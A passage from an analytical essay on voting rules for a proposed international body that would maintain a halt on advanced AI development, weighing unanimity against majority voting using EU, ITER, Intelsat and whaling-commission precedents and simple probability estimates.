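In a council of two, a simple majority is two votes, the same as unanimity, so the choice between the two rules has no effect until a third member joins. Unanimity is also easier to reach in a small council. If each member independently has a 90% chance of accepting, a unanimous vote succeeds 81% of the time with two members and 21% of the time with 15. Scher and colleagues keep the council small for this reason.

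The enlargements of the 1980s did not measurably slow the EU's law-making, which suggests that such arithmetic overstates how much new members slow decisions. Still, the council's small size weakens the prediction that unanimity would cause long delays.

Unequal power makes a majority rule less likely to work as written. A majority of 15 states could vote to tighten the halt against the wishes of the United States or China, but it could hardly force either to comply. Members would probably look for a text that both powers accepted, which would make majority voting work more like unanimity.

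Weighted voting could make this arrangement explicit. Forethought gives the example of ITER, an international fusion project in which the EU has about 45% of the votes and each other member about 10%, though many issues require unanimity.

Intelsat, an organization for communications satellites, had a rule that might suit a halt body better. The United States could have built the system alone but accepted some limits on its control. Under the early agreements, important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the total, which required some European support. After 60 days, the extra share fell to 8.5%, which the United States could get without Europe. A halt body could use a falling threshold for technical limits, so that opponents could delay an update but not block it forever. China would be unlikely to accept a version that only the United States could veto.

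When security stakes make members disagree strongly, the gridlock interval widens most under unanimity, so the voting rule should matter more for whether a halt body can change its policy at all. The rule may matter less for speed, because governments that disagree about their survival are likely to be slow under any rule, and a shared fear of imminent disaster could make them fast under any rule. The EU estimates come mostly from farm, trade and market laws and don't cover either situation well.

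The EU also passes many laws, while a halt body would vote repeatedly on one main question. Bargaining would be harder because a government could not give way on this year's vote in return for support on a different law next month. It would have to trade across unrelated subjects, as Hungary did when it blocked a loan to Ukraine over oil deliveries.

Rare votes also favor unanimity in Maggi and Morelli's model, because outvoted members have less future cooperation to lose by defying the result. A halt may have no meaningful median duration. Researchers can estimate how long EU proposals take because most eventually pass, but a proposal to lift the halt could fail every year for decades.

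Weak enforcement reduces the advantage of majority voting if decisiveness includes carrying out decisions as well as adopting them. A halt body might have stronger enforcement tools than most organizations. In Scher and colleagues' draft, governments would have to move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities, where violations would be easier to detect. Detection would put real pressure on small countries, but less on the United States or China.

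Both drafts also let members leave with 12 months' notice, which is shorter than the 580-day median. A government that wanted to resume development might therefore leave sooner than it could win a vote. It would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters first, and other states could still attack its AI facilities if they believed it was developing superintelligence. These conditions would probably deter most governments from leaving, but a major power might refuse to accept them.

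Because members could leave, a demanding rule for lifting the halt could keep it formally in force even after the most important member had left, as Japan left the International Whaling Commission. That member would also have leverage in any vote, because the others would know that it could leave if outvoted, which could end the halt.

These differences make the EU evidence most useful for predicting routine changes to technical limits and least useful for predicting decisions on lifting the halt. Few members, unequal power, weak enforcement and the option to exit reduce the expected effect of the formal voting rule. The security stakes and deciding the same question repeatedly could increase that effect, but only if the major powers accept being outvoted.

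### Slow decisions as protection and as a danger

Scher and colleagues see the difficulty of amending their agreement as an advantage, because short-term pressure cannot easily weaken it. Governments that keep a halt too long can still lift it later, but if they lift it too early and somebody builds a superintelligence that humans cannot control, they may have no chance to reverse the decision. On this view, a body that rarely decides to lift a halt is working as intended.

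The protection that unanimity adds depends on how members make mistakes. Suppose 15 members judge independently whether resuming is safe, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If resuming is dangerous, a simple majority votes to resume about 0.4% of the time, and a unanimous vote to resume is almost impossible. If resuming is safe, a simple majority lifts the halt 99.6% of the time, while a council that requires unanimity lifts it only 3.5% of the time. In this case, unanimity adds a little safety but keeps the halt in place almost indefinitely, even when resuming is safe.

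In a council of two, both members would make the mistake together 4% of the time. That risk is low for a single vote, but supporters of resuming could ask again every year and would have to win only once. If errors are independent from year to year, the chance of at least one mistaken decision over 20 years is 56%, compared with 8% for a 15-member council that decides by simple majority. Adding independent members could therefore protect the halt better than giving two powers a veto.

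Governments would not judge independently, however, because they would read the same safety tests and hear from the same AI companies. Their errors would often coincide, so a larger council would offer less protection than these figures suggest. A veto would help most if at least one member had its own experts and no strong interest in resuming.

The opposite view is that an indecisive halt body would be dangerous because circumstances would change. Training methods could improve until the limit was too high, and a member could then veto lowering it. A member might also block an inspection that could expose a forbidden system it was building in secret. According to Forethought, people who work at international organizations that decide by consensus rate them as worse at solving problems. The survey measures opinion rather than results, but it is consistent with this concern.

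A halt that members cannot lift also has drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the halt they propose would give up some benefits of AI. They suggest that members might lift it once alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue intended goals, has years of proven success and experts agree that its methods work, but they leave the exact conditions open. A member with a veto could always argue that the evidence was not yet good enough, and the others could not tell whether it was being cautious or trying to extract a concession. More precise conditions would leave less room for such objections, although nobody yet knows which tests would be convincing.

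Negotiators could try to meet both concerns by making the halt hard to lift and easy to tighten. They could require a large majority to raise a limit but only a small majority to lower it, and exclude an accused state from votes about its own conduct. The main difficulty is that a government unsure about a restriction has more reason to oppose it if it will be hard to remove. Temporary restrictions are easier to accept, but they lapse unless members renew them, so a single veto could again end them.

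Scher and colleagues also worry that overzealous officials could impose restrictions that inconvenience the public for little benefit. The United States and China might refuse to join a body in which others could tighten restrictions against their will, so a voting rule that looks best once the halt is in force could prevent the halt from starting.
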